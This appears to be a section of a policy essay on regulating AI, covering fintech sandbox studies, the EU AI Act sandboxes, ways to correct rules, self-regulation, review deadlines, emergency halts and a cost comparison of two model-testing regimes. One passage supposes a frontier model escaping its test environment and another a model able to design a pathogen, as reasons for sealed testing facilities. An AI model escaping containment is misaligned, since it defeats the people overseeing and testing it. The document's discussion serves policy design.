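In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) compared companies that had entered the British sandbox with companies that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, participants raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000, and were 50% more likely to raise any. They also filed more patents. About 75% were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60% of similar companies that never took part.

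The case officers' advice seems to be part of the reason. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help. Young companies and foreign investors responded more strongly, which suggests that supervision also reassured investors who knew little about a company.

However, the regulator accepted only 118 of 375 applicants and chose those whose innovations looked most useful to consumers. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this selection bias, but can't remove it if companies applied just as their products were becoming ready for investment. Cornelli and colleagues also couldn't measure whether customers were better off. That matters more to a safety regulator than how much money participants raised, since a sandbox could help them raise it simply by officially endorsing risky products. *The Impact of the Regulatory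 Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits that spread beyond the participants.

AI sandboxes are newer. Spain chose 12 high-risk AI systems for a trial in 2025 and used the experience to write 16 guides to the EU's AI Act. The guides may help other companies comply, but they aren't evidence that the systems in the trial became safer or reached customers sooner. The Act protects sandbox participants from its fines if they follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith, though they remain liable for any harm.

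A regulatory sandbox suits a hiring program better than a frontier model. Limiting a payment app to 500 customers limits the possible losses, but it takes only one user to misuse a model that can design a pathogen, and a cap on customers would not contain a model that escapes its test environment. Supervised trials of such models would have to take place in a sealed facility.

### Correcting mistakes

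Some rules will turn out to be wrong, so legislators should decide in advance how officials can change them. An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider a law, but it also lets protection end if legislators do nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because legislators didn't renew it. A scheduled review is safer for protections against irreversible harm, since the rule stays in force until somebody replaces it. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency powers and strict limits on research, because a government may be reluctant to give those up.

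Reviews also give lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that companies have much more reason than consumers to influence a rule, because each company has more at stake. Companies can gain influence without corruption, since regulators may depend on the industry for expertise or hope to work there later. A review every two years would suit a frontier developer with 50 lobbyists better than a charity with one policy analyst. Officials could limit the developer's advantage by publishing the evidence for each change and paying independent experts to challenge it.

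Some people want the industry to write the rules under supervision, as American stockbrokers do, and the Trump administration is considering the idea. All frontier developers would have to join a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law. Lawfare explains that a company could appeal first to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. Members understand the technology and could update rules quickly. But they could also agree on weak rules, or on rules too expensive for a new competitor to follow, so the supervisor would need the power to reject both.

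Appeals protect developers from mistaken or biased decisions, but a developer needs a published standard to show that a decision was wrong. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

Deadlines keep regulators from blocking a product by doing nothing, but they can also lead to hasty decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved just before the US drug regulator's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the regulator's staff disputed the data. The law also has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval is reasonable for a model that has passed a screening test. For one that has failed, officials could allow a limited release to vetted users until they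 finish the review.

An emergency power lets the regulator bypass the stricter limits and longer deadlines that usually apply when a danger appears suddenly. For example, the regulator could halt a model immediately for 14 days but need a court's approval to extend the halt. The short limit lets officials act on incomplete evidence without turning a temporary order into an unofficial ban.

### One testing duty, written two ways

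Suppose a country wants developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and 100 models a year are powerful enough to need checking. Both laws in the table cover all 100. A full review again costs $2 million, and a quick screening test costs $50,000.

| Choice | Costly version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a full review | All 100 models | The 15 that the screening test flags, plus 5 others chosen at random |
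| Method | A list of tests written into the statute | Tests that the regulator updates, or an equally good alternative |
| Waiting time | 90 days on average, with no deadline | 7 days for screening, or 30 days in all with a full review |
| Updates to a model | Each counts as a new model | The developer retests only the abilities that may have changed |
| Outside safety researchers | No access before approval | Supervised access during the review |
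| Correction | No review date or special appeal | Yearly review, quick appeals and 14-day emergency orders |
| Cost of testing | $200 million a year | $45 million a year |
| Total delay | 9,000 model-days a year | 1,160 model-days a year |

The cheaper version saves $155 million and avoids nearly 90% of the delay, but 80 models go on sale with only a screening test. If those models caused over $155 million more harm a year than they would have after a full review, the extra harm would outweigh the money saved, though the shorter delays might still justify the cheaper version.

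The random reviews show the regulator how often the screening test fails, but only slowly. If the test had cleared 85 models and 2 of them were dangerous, five random reviews would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one. That may be acceptable when the danger is a break-in at one company, but not when a single mistake could cause a pandemic, so the regulator should give the few most capable models a full review whatever their screening results. Reviewing ten more models a year would cost $20 million and still leave the law far cheaper than the costly version.
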